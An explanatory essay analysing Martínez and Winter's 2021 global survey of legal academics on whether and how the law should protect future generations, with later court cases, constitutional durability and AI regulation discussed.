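# Martínez and Winter's Global Survey of Legal Academics on Protecting Future Generations

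## Why legal academics were asked, and how the survey was built

In their 2021 working paper *Protecting Future Generations: A Global Survey of Legal Academics*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter report what 516 legal academics think the law does, should do and can do for people who do not yet exist. On average, the respondents wanted the law to protect people living 100 or more years from now about three times as much as they thought it already did.

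The idea behind the survey is longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define roughly as the view that having a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists think about thousands or even millions of years, far beyond the few decades or perhaps a century considered in familiar appeals to think ahead about climate or poverty. They focus largely on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and worry especially about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence.

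Martinez and Winter (2022), in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, use "legal longtermism" for views that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. This is a weaker claim than longtermism, because someone can want the law to do something for people in 2200 without thinking that those people's welfare is a key moral priority today.

### The problem in 2021

Legislators answer to voters, and future people cannot vote. Winter pointed out in Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), a podcast interview, that they have no lobby either. He thought the courts might serve them better, because courts in liberal democracies protect people who are outvoted.

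But a court hears only parties with standing, the capacity to bring a lawsuit. In the United States, a plaintiff must have suffered harm or face immediate danger, and harms to future generations do not meet that test, as Riley Harris notes in a summary of the working paper. Martínez and Winter wrote that no court had granted future generations standing, but the Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, lists a handful of exceptions in its review of the survey, including *Minors Oposa* in the Supreme Court of the Philippines.

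In the executive branch, the problem is discounting. When US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, they shrink each later effect by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly rate. At a rate of 3%, a million dollars of harm avoided a century from now counts as 1,000,000/1.03^100, or about $52,000. Over 1,000 years, a trillion dollars counts as about 15 cents. The usual reasons for discounting are that money invested now grows and that later people will probably be richer. The dispute is over applying it to the interests of later people themselves, which, Harris reports, most philosophers and many economists find unjustified.

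Constitutions offered more protection on paper. Winter told the Hear This Idea podcast that 81 of them protect future generations, a figure from Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler's count across 196 countries. But Nigeria and South Sudan had written funds for future generations into their constitutions and never created them.

Winter taught law at ITAM, a Mexican university, and was a visiting scholar in psychology at Harvard. Martínez was a graduate student in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both belonged to the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that Winter had founded and that later became the Institute for Law & AI. The group held that legal scholars should choose their research questions by working out explicitly which matter most. In a self-description that the legal news site beSpacific reprinted, it divided its work into "meta-level"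 research on which problems lawyers should take up and "object-level" research on the problems themselves. Winter, Martínez and eight co-authors set out the group's research agenda in January 2021.

Winter acknowledged in the interview that setting priorities does not by itself commit anyone to longtermism, but the group had chosen to focus on future generations. The people who wrote the survey's questions therefore already believed that the law neglects future generations. Their belief is a reason to check the wording of the questions closely, but not to discard the answers.

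Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics because they saw little research on how far the law can or should protect future generations, and they wanted the judgment of people who know the law. Writers on longtermism had also tended to assume that most people find its principles odd, so the main job was to persuade them. A survey can test that assumption. The method is part of experimental jurisprudence, which uses surveys and experiments to study questions of legal theory.

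### Respondents and questions

The respondents worked at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world, mostly in countries whose law descends from England's and where past court decisions bind later ones. Harris reports that 88.6% were professors, 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal, 9.3% came from Asia and 5.2% from Africa. The rest came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas. Neither Harris nor Martínez and Winter, in their 2022 essay, say how the invitations went out or what share of those invited replied.

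Each respondent rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and also how much it should. The prompt defined welfare broadly, as "the rights, interests, and/or well-being" of the group. Four of the groups were humans at different distances in time:

- people living now
- people living up to 25 years from now
- people living 25 to 100 years from now
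- people living more than 100 years from now, the "far future"

The list also included people outside the respondent's jurisdiction, non-human animals, the environment and artificial intelligence. The best guide to the scale's end points is a companion survey of US adults, reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), which modelled its questions on this one. Its scale ran from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible").

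The protection gap is desired protection minus current protection. Generous scoring distorts this difference less than it distorts either rating, because a respondent who scores everything high raises both. But a respondent could give every group 100, so rating people in 2200 higher did not require rating people alive today lower. The ratings therefore show that respondents want more protection for a group, but not what anyone would give up to provide it.

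On standing, Martínez and Winter asked whether existing doctrine offers a reasonable legal basis for letting each group sue. They counted both "lean towards" and "accept" as endorsement, and kept answers such as "it depends" in the total when calculating percentages. They took this method from a 2014 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers.

Respondents also said whether they agreed or disagreed that there are feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the future. They judged this claim for the long-term future (at least 100 years from now) and the very long-term future (at least 1,000), then for specific areas of law, such as constitutional and criminal law, and specific risks, such as climate change and nuclear war. The Environmental Law Institute explains that anyone who agreed "somewhat", "moderately" or "strongly" counted as agreeing. A high percentage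 can therefore include many respondents who agreed only mildly.

Martínez and Winter used a bootstrap to put confidence intervals around their estimates. A computer draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the answers given, recalculates the estimate for each sample, and uses the spread of the results to measure chance error. With 516 answers, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about four points either way, and a little more on questions that some people skipped. Chance error is therefore a minor concern. A larger one is that the people who answered may differ from those who did not, which the bootstrap does not address.

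### Whom the sample represents

The survey was less global than its title suggests. Asia and Africa, where most of humanity lives, together supplied 14.5% of the sample, about 75 people. The range of legal traditions was narrower still. Winter named Germany and Brazil as countries whose constitutions give future generations strong protection in practice, and neither is an English-speaking common-law country. Because the survey asked academics about "your country's legal system" and recruited in the common-law world, it would mostly miss systems like these.

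Martínez and Winter report that the main pattern held across countries of origin, gender, age, politics and type of legal training. Harris adds that respondents living in Asia answered some questions differently. Both statements can be true if the differences lay outside the main pattern, but about 48 respondents are too few to tell us much about Asia. In *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), Martínez and Winter described the earlier evidence as covering "the Anglosphere" and called it an open question whether other cultures share these views.

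Martínez also surveyed over 600 US law professors with Kevin Tobia of Georgetown University. Their paper, *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (2023), describes how they recruited participants. In the summer of 2021 they sent 3,246 emails to professors at fifty highly ranked law schools, and 555 took part, a rate of 17.1%, though this is not direct evidence of the global survey's response rate. They also posted an open link, which brought in over a hundred more professors. Only 19% of the open-link group were women, against 33% and 31% in the two emailed groups, and Martínez and Tobia trusted the emailed samples more. The way professors were invited affected who took part, so it matters that accounts of the global survey leave out how its participants were invited.

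Martínez and Tobia concede that people interested in legal theory may have been more willing to answer questions about it. One good reply they give is that about 87% of their respondents did not list jurisprudence as a specialism, and those who did gave different answers on only a handful of questions. Their weaker reply is that selection matters less as a sample covers more of the population, and theirs covered over a sixth of the professors at the fifty schools. The sample would still be biased if the professors who did not respond think differently.

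The global survey is weaker on both points. The United States alone had 9,494 full-time law professors in 2019, so the survey's 516 participants are a small share of English-speaking legal academics. None of the categories that Martínez and Winter name in their breakdown measures prior interest in future generations. If the invitation mentioned the subject, it would have appealed most to people who already cared about future generations.

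The global sample's liberal lean probably doesn't come from the survey's focus on the future. In the US survey, whose questions weren't specifically about the future, about 81% of the professors who replied from the top twenty schools called themselves at least somewhat liberal, almost the same share as in the global sample. Law faculties probably lean liberal in general, or liberal professors answer more surveys.

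### Opinion as evidence about law

Even with a perfect sample, drawing conclusions about the law from what legal academics believe would require an argument. Martínez and Tobia take theirs from Ilya Somin, a law professor who had reviewed a draft of their article. Somin argued that law professors are experts, and that broad agreement among experts often points to the truth. Some theories ground law in the shared practice of legal officials, and if professors count among those officials, their agreement helps determine what the law is. Professors also train lawyers, who go on to shape the law. Some professors change the law more directly, as Catharine MacKinnon did when the US Supreme Court eventually adopted her argument that sexual harassment is a form of sex discrimination.

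Because law professors can influence the law, a survey of their views is a useful hint of where the law may go, even to a reader who thinks those views are wrong.

The standard objection to such surveys is that opinions about the law do not settle what it is or should be. Felipe Jiménez, a legal theorist, has a chapter on *The Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence* in the same Cambridge handbook as Martínez and Winter's 2025 study. Even if most professors believe that people born in 2150 have grounds to sue and want more protection for them, a judge will still turn to the statute and the precedents, and somebody still has to show that the protection is owed. The objection has more force against polls of the public than against polls of scholars. Jiménez has argued elsewhere, in an article that Martínez and Tobia cite, that legal scholars and practitioners contribute to the content of the legal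 system.

Martínez and Tobia concede much of this. They say that nobody should settle a question of legal theory by what 51% of law professors accept. They treat strong agreement among experts as a prima facie reason to accept a view, which further evidence can defeat, such as a finding that politics entirely explains the experts' views.

Martínez and Winter also respond to the doubt that legal training gives any insight into how things *should* be. Their example is the question of how best to resolve criminal prosecutions. Answering it requires a goal and a belief about which procedure serves that goal, and law professors know more than others about the procedures even if they are no wiser about the goal. This reply gives some support to the items on legal mechanisms, though those also require skill in forecasting. It supports the ratings of desired protection much less, because how much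 the law should do for people living more than a century from now is almost entirely a question about goals, and a law degree confers no special authority on what we owe our descendants. In the survey of US adults, Martínez and Winter observe that the weight one gives to expert over lay judgment depends largely on whether one takes a democratic or a technocratic view of law.

In Martínez and Tobia's argument, only considered consensus counts as evidence. Law professors have debated textualism, the view that judges should read statutes by their words, in print for decades, so a professor's opinion on it has usually survived some criticism. By Martínez and Winter's own account, the protection of people living a century or more from now had received little study by 2021, so many of the 516 respondents were probably giving a first reaction.

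## The 2021 answers on how much protection and who may sue

The legal academics wanted a threefold increase in protection for people living more than 100 years from now, which would raise it to roughly the level they thought people alive today already had. In their 2022 essay, Martinez and Winter give the increase as "two-and-a-half to three times", a range that also covers their survey of US adults. The working paper's abstract gives the figure for the academics alone as more than three times.

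On both questions, ratings were lower for groups further in the future. Ratings of current protection fell faster with distance than ratings of desired protection, so the gap between the two widened. Winter told the Hear This Idea podcast that this gap was larger for the far future than for any other group in the survey, including animals, the environment and people outside the respondent's jurisdiction. Martínez and Winter add that subgroups such as liberals and conservatives agreed more clearly about future generations than about the other groups.

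### Ratios, gaps and a scale that stops at 100

A rating of 60 does not mean three times as much legal protection as a rating of 20. The scale has no unit, such as statutes or money, and the step from 10 to 20 may mean more or less to a respondent than the step from 80 to 90. Protection also takes different forms for different groups. People who will be born in 2150 cannot yet vote, call the police or sue a landlord, as people alive today can, so an academic who gave both groups a 60 probably had different laws in mind for each.

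Ratings also cannot exceed 100, so a group's rating can triple only if it starts at 33 or below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the academics wanted protection to rise from 60 to 100 for people alive now and from 20 to 60 for people in the far future. The first rating would rise by only two-thirds and the second would triple, although both gaps are 40 points.

Ratios and gaps can therefore rank groups differently, as they did in the companion survey of US adults. Martínez and Winter report that those adults rated the environment's current protection at 40 and its desired protection at 85, compared with 25 and 63 for far-future people. The environment has the larger gap, at 44 points compared with 38, but far-future people have the higher ratio of desired to current protection, at 2.5 compared with 2.1.

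This makes it less certain that the gap is largest for far-future people, as Martínez and Winter say in the 2022 essay about both of their surveys. Among US adults, that is true only if "gap" means the ratio of desired to current protection, which is how the "difference" was tested in the paper on those adults. The academics' ranking may also rest on ratios, in which case it partly reflects how little protection they thought far-future people already had. There is better support for the finding that the gap widens for people further in the future, since among US adults, at least, it does so whether measured as a ratio or by subtraction.

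### How much the academics discounted later people

Harris notes that the academics wanted more protection for people alive now than for future people, and more than people alive now currently have. Winter acknowledged on the podcast that the answers showed "not a zero discount rate", though a much lower one than the academics saw in current law.

The reported pattern gives a rough upper limit on that discount. If the average rating of current far-future protection was c, desired far-future protection was about 3c, a gap of 2c. Current protection for people alive now was also about 3c, and their gap was smaller than 2c, so the academics wanted less than 5c for them. Desired protection for people alive now was therefore less than 5/3 of that for people a century away. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is a discount of at most about 0.5% a year. If "gap" meant the ratio of desired to current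 protection, the same reasoning gives a factor of less than 3, or at most about 1.1% a year.

By comparison, a 3% discount rate gives a factor of 19. The comparison is loose, because a rating is not a sum of money and the far-future group has no end date. Still, the academics' answers differ greatly from the discounting in cost-benefit analysis and, to a lesser extent, from the view that a person's welfare counts the same whenever they live.

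The academics may have given later people lower ratings because they doubted that today's law can reach that far into the future, or expected those people to be richer and need less help, rather than because they cared less. The scale also doesn't account for the number of people in each group. Everyone who will live more than a century from now belongs to one group, which could be far larger than the present population, and longtermists rest much of their argument on its size. A respondent who rated that group 60 and people alive now 90 may or may not have considered how many people it includes.

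The academics gave up nothing by choosing higher scores, and they also wanted more protection for animals and for people in other countries. Some of the gap between the protection they wanted for far-future people and the protection they thought the law gives them therefore reflects a general wish for more protective law. The part specific to the future is the amount by which this gap exceeds the gap for people alive now.

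### Who has a legal basis to sue

On standing, the academics judged whether each group has a reasonable legal basis to sue under existing doctrine, in at least some cases. The Environmental Law Institute gives the percentages who thought so:

| Group | Saw a reasonable legal basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 99% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
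| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

For sentient artificial intelligence, assuming that it exists, the figure was just over one-third, according to Martínez and Winter.

The group that the academics thought the law neglects most also ranks below animals and rivers on access to court. The margin of error is about four points, so the 51% may not be a true majority. But the other 49% includes answers such as "it depends" as well as "no".

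Some respondents may have thought of today's children, many of whom will still be alive late this century and can already sue through a guardian. This could help explain the drop from 68% to 51%, which is otherwise odd because nobody born in 2090 or 2190 can appear in court today.

The non-identity problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy, may explain some of the doubt about both groups. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant made them worse off. But a country's energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so a different policy would eventually lead to different people being born. Someone born in 2150 could hardly say that the old policy harmed them if they would not have existed without it. Koistinen (2025) reports in *Litigating for the Future* that critics think this argument makes too much of one influence on who is born and ignores countless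 others. The problem is more awkward for standing, which often requires harm to a particular person, than for the protection ratings, because anyone can want the law to protect whoever is alive in 2150.

An academic who firmly answers yes to the standing question commits to rather little. One imaginable case is enough to justify a yes, and a legal basis can be reasonable without being the better argument, since lawyers who lose often had a reasonable basis too. Harris points out that equally strong arguments may exist on the other side, or that judges may be applying the law incorrectly. An academic could also find a basis in doctrine and hope that no court ever uses it, since the question was about the law as it stands.

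"Existing doctrine" also differs from country to country. The Environmental Law Institute notes that standing is a central obstacle to climate cases in the United States but less of a barrier in developing countries, so an American and an Indian academic could give opposite answers and both be right about their own law. The institute still took the percentages as a sign of "growing success" to come for cases on behalf of future generations, the environment and animals. That forecast depends on the views of judges, whom Martínez and Winter did not survey.

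### Minors Oposa and Rabab Ali

The Environmental Law Institute names two Supreme Court cases, one from the Philippines and one from Pakistan, that count against the claim in the working paper's abstract that no court had granted future generations standing. Harris agrees with the claim, citing a 2020 article by the legal scholar Sanja Bogojević.

In the Philippine case, *Minors Oposa*, a group of children sued the environment secretary through their parents to make him cancel the country's timber licences. They said they represented their own generation and generations yet unborn. A trial court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1993. On whether the children could sue for succeeding generations, the judges wrote, "We find no difficulty in ruling that they can" (quoted in University College Cork's case database entry, *Oposa v Factoran*). They based this on "intergenerational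 responsibility". According to ESCR-Net's case note, *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al*, the judges held that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also performing their duty to protect that right for later generations. The court sent the case back for trial without cancelling any licences itself.

Whether future generations had standing in *Minors Oposa* depends on how one understands representation. When a guardian sues for a baby, lawyers say that the baby has standing, and by that analogy the unborn had standing too. But the children who sued also had a constitutional right of their own, which was enough to support the case even if they had never mentioned the unborn. So the judges did not have to decide whether anyone could sue for the unborn if no living person had a claim.

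The abstract's statement is correct only on this stricter reading, which it does not spell out. The survey question did not specify a reading either, so a respondent who pictured a child suing on behalf of her descendants could more easily answer yes than one who pictured a plaintiff from 2150.

Readers disagree about the Pakistani case in the same way. In 2016 a seven-year-old, Rabab Ali, petitioned the Supreme Court through her father, a lawyer, on behalf of herself and future generations over the government's coal plans. The court's registrar objected to the petition, but the court overruled him. It allowed a living child to continue with her case and did not rule on what the unborn could claim without her.

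The institute lists *Trillium* in Chile and *Urgenda* in the Netherlands as two further cases that granted standing "on some interpretations". In *Urgenda*, a district court in The Hague accepted in 2015 that an environmental foundation could act for future generations as well as present ones. In 2018 the appeal court saw no need to decide the point, because people already alive would suffer from climate change too.

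### Future generations in court up to 2026

Nina Koistinen of the University of Eastern Finland has made the broadest count of later cases. She collected 83 climate cases that a court or similar body had ruled on by the end of March 2025 and in which the claimants or the court mentioned future generations. More than a third came from the United States. Claimants invoked the rights of future generations in 30 cases, and courts used the language of rights for them in 21.

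In 18 cases the claimants raised future generations but the court never mentioned them in its judgment. In another 14 the court referred to them only when summarising the claimants' arguments. Together these cases make up almost two-fifths of the collection. Koistinen also lists seven cases that failed for lack of standing, including cases in England, Sweden and Virginia. She drew mainly on one university's databases, so the proportions are only a rough guide to climate litigation worldwide.

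The clearest victories for future generations came from outside the common-law countries where Martínez and Winter surveyed academics. In 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court expressly recognised the rights of unborn generations. In 2023 Panama's Supreme Court held that future generations' rights to life, health and a sound environment outweighed economic rights, including those of investors. Koistinen finds that courts in the Global South are generally more open to such arguments, and her examples include India and South Africa, which have common-law roots. US courts have mostly declined to engage with these arguments.

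European courts have protected future generations mainly through living plaintiffs. In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the unborn have no individual rights, though the state has a duty towards them. The young people who won did so because postponing emission cuts would restrict their own freedom later in life. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), ruling that the European Convention on Human Rights protects only individuals "currently alive", so people not yet born have no claim of their own under it. The case was brought by older Swiss women and their association. The association still won, and its victory may well help people born in the next century.

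Plaintiffs have sometimes lost even when courts were willing to grant them standing. The Supreme Court of Alaska called it "perverse public policy" to turn injured people away merely because many others were also injured, but it dismissed the case as a matter for the legislature and the executive. A Pennsylvania court accepted that the state constitution's environmental amendment protects future generations and that the applicants had standing under it, but they lost because the court found it could not give them an effective remedy.

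The law can take future people into account without giving them standing. Australia's planning and environmental laws, for example, require officials to consider fairness between generations. In New South Wales, the planning authorities refused permission for a coal mine partly because the present generation would get the economic benefits while later generations would bear the environmental harm. The company challenged the refusal in court and lost its appeal in 2021.

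In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations, and said that governments should give due regard to the interests of future generations when they make climate policy. They also held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, so a state can hold another responsible without having suffered special injury. This allows more states to bring claims, but individuals, living or unborn, cannot bring cases before that court. The opinion is not binding, though national judges may cite it.

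In the same month, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an advisory opinion recognising a right to a healthy climate. The court said this right protects the shared interests of present and future generations. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights had a similar request pending in March 2026. A post that month on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argued that the African Charter's open-ended notion of "peoples" gives the court a legal basis for recognising obligations to future generations.

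## The 2021 answers on what law can do about the far future and existential risk

Giving people in 2150 more legal protection makes sense only if today's law can affect their lives. In their 2022 essay, Martínez and Winter report that 74.5% of the legal academics thought there were feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the far future, and 40.9% thought so for the very long-term future, 1,000 or more years from now. They also asked whether legal mechanisms are *among the most* predictable and feasible ways of influencing the far future. The working paper's abstract says 72% agreed, while Harris gives about 73%.

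The percentages are close, but a person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who thinks almost nothing has predictable effects a century away may still rank law among the best of a poor set of options, and someone who thinks law works well may think scientific research works better. The comparison matters more to a person deciding where to spend money or a career, but legal academics are less qualified to make it, because most of them have no special knowledge of how law compares with, say, vaccine research.

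Both results include people who agreed only "somewhat". For the very long-term future, 40.9% agreed and fewer disagreed, so at least 18% must have taken neither side.

The questions were also about *influence*, which can be good or bad. Martínez and Winter report the answers under the heading "The law can do more to protect the far future", and their later chapter, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), describes experts as thinking that the law "can and should protect" it. A sceptic about regulation could agree with the survey's statement but reject this reading of it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws entrench established firms, suppress experiments and replace old principles with brittle rules. If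 he is right, law has lasting and fairly predictable effects, most of them bad. But most respondents probably had good effects in mind, since the survey was about protecting future generations.

### Areas of law and kinds of risk

The Environmental Law Institute gives the percentages who saw feasible, predictable mechanisms in each area of law:

| Area of law | 100 or more years | 1,000 or more years |
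|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional | 82% | 43% |
| Property | 78% | 44% |
| International | 77% | 47% |
| Tort (civil liability for harm) | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative | 72% | 37% |
| Contract | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal | 63% | 32% |

Every area of law had majority support at 100 years, but only environmental law did at 1,000. Environmental law deals with lasting problems, such as radioactive waste and species extinction, so respondents could easily think of a relevant rule. The areas also overlap. The institute points out that 158 of 196 constitutions contain some form of environmental protection, so support for environmental law may partly be support for constitutional law.

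The academics also judged whether legal mechanisms could influence the far future on seven problems. The Environmental Law Institute puts agreement at 84% for climate change, 78% for animal welfare, 74% for both space governance and global poverty, 66% for nuclear war, 65% for biological risk, and 56% for artificial intelligence.

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, the risks that most worry longtermists, rank at the bottom. Winter suggested on the Hear This Idea podcast that this is because people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to solve the alignment problem, which is making advanced AI do what people intend. The availability heuristic, the habit of giving more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, could also explain the ranking. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the number of climate cases worldwide nearly doubled between 2017 and 2020,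 so in 2021 a law professor could have named several, though few could have named one about an engineered pandemic.

The time horizon may also have lowered the scores for these risks. Respondents asked about AI and the world 100 or more years from now may reasonably have doubted that today's statutes could govern AI systems in 2121. But if a catastrophe is possible within decades, the more important question is whether law can help prevent it soon.

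### Why environmental law scored higher than law

Of the respondents, 86% agreed that environmental law contains a feasible, predictable mechanism for influencing the far future, but only 74.5% agreed that law as a whole does. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because environmental law is part of law.

Suppose the same 200 people answered both questions. At these rates, 172 of them agreed about environmental law and 149 about law as a whole. Even if all 149 were among the 172, that leaves 23 others, so at least 11.5% of the group saw a mechanism in environmental law but not in law as a whole. For the very long-term future, the same subtraction (55 minus 40.9) gives at least 14.1%.

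Constitutional, property and international law also scored higher than law as a whole at both time horizons, as did two of the seven problems, climate change and animal welfare.

Winter called the result for environmental law one of the survey's funniest, and said that he and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description easier to believe. If respondents made this mistake in the survey, the 86% for environmental law is too high.

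Harris suggests instead that the 1,000-year figure for law as a whole, about 41%, is too low. The experts may have underestimated what law can do when asked about "law" in the abstract, and naming a specific area may have reminded them of mechanisms they had overlooked. The same could be true of the 100-year answers.

Lawyers do make this kind of mistake in their own work. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies in which attorneys judged injury, child custody and antitrust cases. The attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail, and their probabilities for a full set of competing outcomes tended to add up to more than 100%. Spelling out the ways to win also made rejecting a settlement offer more likely, while spelling out the ways to lose made accepting it more likely. A total above 100% means that at least some of the probabilities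 are too high, which slightly favors Martínez and Winter's explanation. But Harris could still be right about a question as vague as whether "law" can influence the world a thousand years from now.

Some of the inconsistency may also be mild. A respondent who neither agreed nor disagreed about law as a whole but agreed "somewhat" about environmental law gave answers only one step apart on the scale.

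Different people may also have answered the two questions, since Harris notes that some items had fewer respondents. But this would remove the problem entirely only if many people had skipped questions selectively. If all 516 answered the general question, about 384 agreed with it. For those 384 to make up 86% of the answers on environmental law, only 447 people could have answered that item. The other 69 must have skipped it, and none of them could have agreed about law as a whole. For the very long-term future, about 130 such people must have skipped the item.

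Whatever the cause, a change of wording moved agreement by 11 to 14 points, about three times the margin of error. A large majority agreed about the far future under either wording, but only one wording produced a majority for the very long-term future.

### Whether anyone can foresee such effects

Martínez and Winter acknowledged in the working paper's abstract that one might doubt whether legal scholars can estimate law's long-term impact, because of the conjunction fallacy and availability bias. They proposed putting the questions to forecasters in future research. Practised forecasters might well avoid rating a part above the whole. But they earn their reputations on questions settled within months or years, and nobody has a track record of predictions about the next century.

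Philosophers have raised a deeper doubt, which they call cluelessness. Any important act has countless side effects over the centuries. Together, these may matter more than the intended effect, and we may have no good way to tell whether they are good or bad on balance. A strict nuclear safety law, for instance, might prevent an accident, but it might also keep coal plants open longer and so add to climate change.

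Thorstad makes a related argument in *The scope of longtermism*, that long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Harris's *Summary* of that paper lists two of his reasons as "rapid diminution", where an act may have no lasting effects, and "washing out", where we may be unable to predict the lasting effects it does have.

Martínez and Winter called the survey's percentages "striking" in light of these concerns. The percentages show that most of the legal academics surveyed did not share the concerns or had not thought of them, but they don't show that the concerns are mistaken. The 74.5% of respondents would be wrong if nobody can predict what a statute will do in a century.

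The best reply is that a law can affect the far future even if it doesn't last. A treaty that prevented a nuclear war in 2030 would affect everyone born afterwards, even if governments abandoned it in 2031. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models choices of this kind while allowing for how hard it is to predictably change the distant future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in developing countries, which would yield an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research on preventing pandemics, which might avert an existential catastrophe. Tarsney allows for later events that cancel the difference. For example, humanity could survive one pandemic because of the research and then die out in another.

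Fading effects are therefore less of a problem for laws that aim to prevent a catastrophe than for laws that must stay in force for centuries. But the academics were less confident in law's power over nuclear war, pandemics and AI than in its power over climate change or animal welfare.

### How long laws last

Constitutions, which are supposed to be a country's most durable laws, had lasted only 17 years on average since 1789, according to Thomas Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and James Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2009). If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a constitution with that average lifespan would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 100 years.

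The average lifespan of a constitution varies widely by region. Brian Christopher Jones, a constitutional scholar at the University of Liverpool, calculated in November 2025 that constitutions have lasted a mean of 15 years in Latin America and the Caribbean, 43 in Western Europe and North America and 52 in Oceania. The same calculation with a 43-year average gives a constitution about a 10% chance of lasting 100 years. Even this is probably too low, because Jones's averages include constitutions that are still in force and will last longer. Eight of the 25 constitutions now in force in Western Europe and North America are already more than a century old.

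The constitutions of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have all lasted at least 124 years, according to Jones's dating. Martínez and Winter recruited in the English-speaking world, so many of their respondents had probably spent their careers under unusually durable constitutions. That may have made them more optimistic than colleagues in countries with less durable constitutions, such as Ecuador.

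Harris offers Roman law as an example of far longer influence, since it still shapes many civil law systems. The emperor Justinian's lawyers compiled it in the sixth century, so its influence has passed the survey's 1,000-year mark. But Western Europe largely neglected the compilation for centuries until Italian scholars began studying it again in the eleventh, which nobody in Justinian's Constantinople could have predicted. Roman law is also a rare success, as a great many ancient laws left little trace. It shows that law can have effects for 1,000 years, but is much weaker evidence that anyone can choose those effects in advance.

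### Constitutional mechanisms on paper and in practice

Martínez and Winter also asked the academics to compare five ways for a constitution to protect future generations:

- protecting them from discrimination
- spending 1% of GDP on safeguarding humanity against existential risk
- giving them explicit standing
- creating a commission to oversee their protection
- making the protection of the future an explicit goal of the state

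The spending rule and explicit standing ranked slightly ahead of the other clauses. Harris stresses that the differences were small, so the ranking is a weak guide to which clause a country should adopt. The support for explicit standing makes sense given the earlier finding that only 51% thought existing doctrine gave people living more than 100 years from now a reasonable basis to sue.

In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araújo and Koessler (2021) found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations in 2021. In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay of the same title, they explain that before 1990 these references appeared mostly in preambles, among words like "liberty" and "justice". Later constitutions more often imposed duties on the state, usually to protect the environment or natural resources.

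Constitutional protections are often weaker in practice than in the text, even in the four countries that Araújo and Koessler identified as having strong protection. Hungary has an ombudsman for future generations who has opened investigations and intervened in court cases, but the office is weaker than the one it replaced. Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the constitution's environmental article has some legal force but set a very high threshold for enforcing it. In Brazil, a Supreme Court justice gave the government 60 days to produce a plan against deforestation, but another justice paused the ruling by asking for more time.

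In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that courts can enforce Article 20a of the German constitution, and it struck down parts of the country's climate law. The ruling is the best counterexample to an objection from a reader who commented on Martínez and Winter's 2022 essay. The reader argued that the future is too unpredictable for enforceable rules, so legislators can write little more than mission statements, and gave Article 20a as an example.

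Winter's "best guess" from Araújo and Koessler's cases was that constitutions should extend the fundamental rights of living people to those in the far future, because dedicated funds and commissioners had not led to the strongest protection. He also thought that broad clauses might age better than precise ones, since judges could read more into them as moral concern widened. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton's findings partly conflict with this, since more specific constitutions tend to last longer, as do those that are easier to amend and those that more people helped to adopt.

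### Artificial intelligence since 2021

The survey's 56% result for AI is its most dated, because the academics answered before ChatGPT was released in 2022 and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. By 2026, legal scholars were debating specific ways to regulate AI. In *At the boundary*, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) describe proposals to register AI agents and the most advanced models, and to license private companies that would develop regulatory technology.

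Winter pointed out in 2021 that AI is also subject to laws without "AI" in their titles, such as general rules on product safety. He gave the example of endangerment law. An arsonist can receive extra punishment if someone was in the building, even if that person escaped unhurt. Some laws also punish setting fire to an empty building, because the arsonist risked putting somebody in danger. Winter thought the same reasoning might cover a developer who builds transformative AI without making sure it is safe, even if nobody can yet say exactly what the danger is or whom it threatens.

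Legal academics would probably be more confident today in what law can do about AI, if only because they can think of more AI laws. But the answers on environmental law suggest that concrete examples can make people more likely to agree that law can help, without making the law any more effective.

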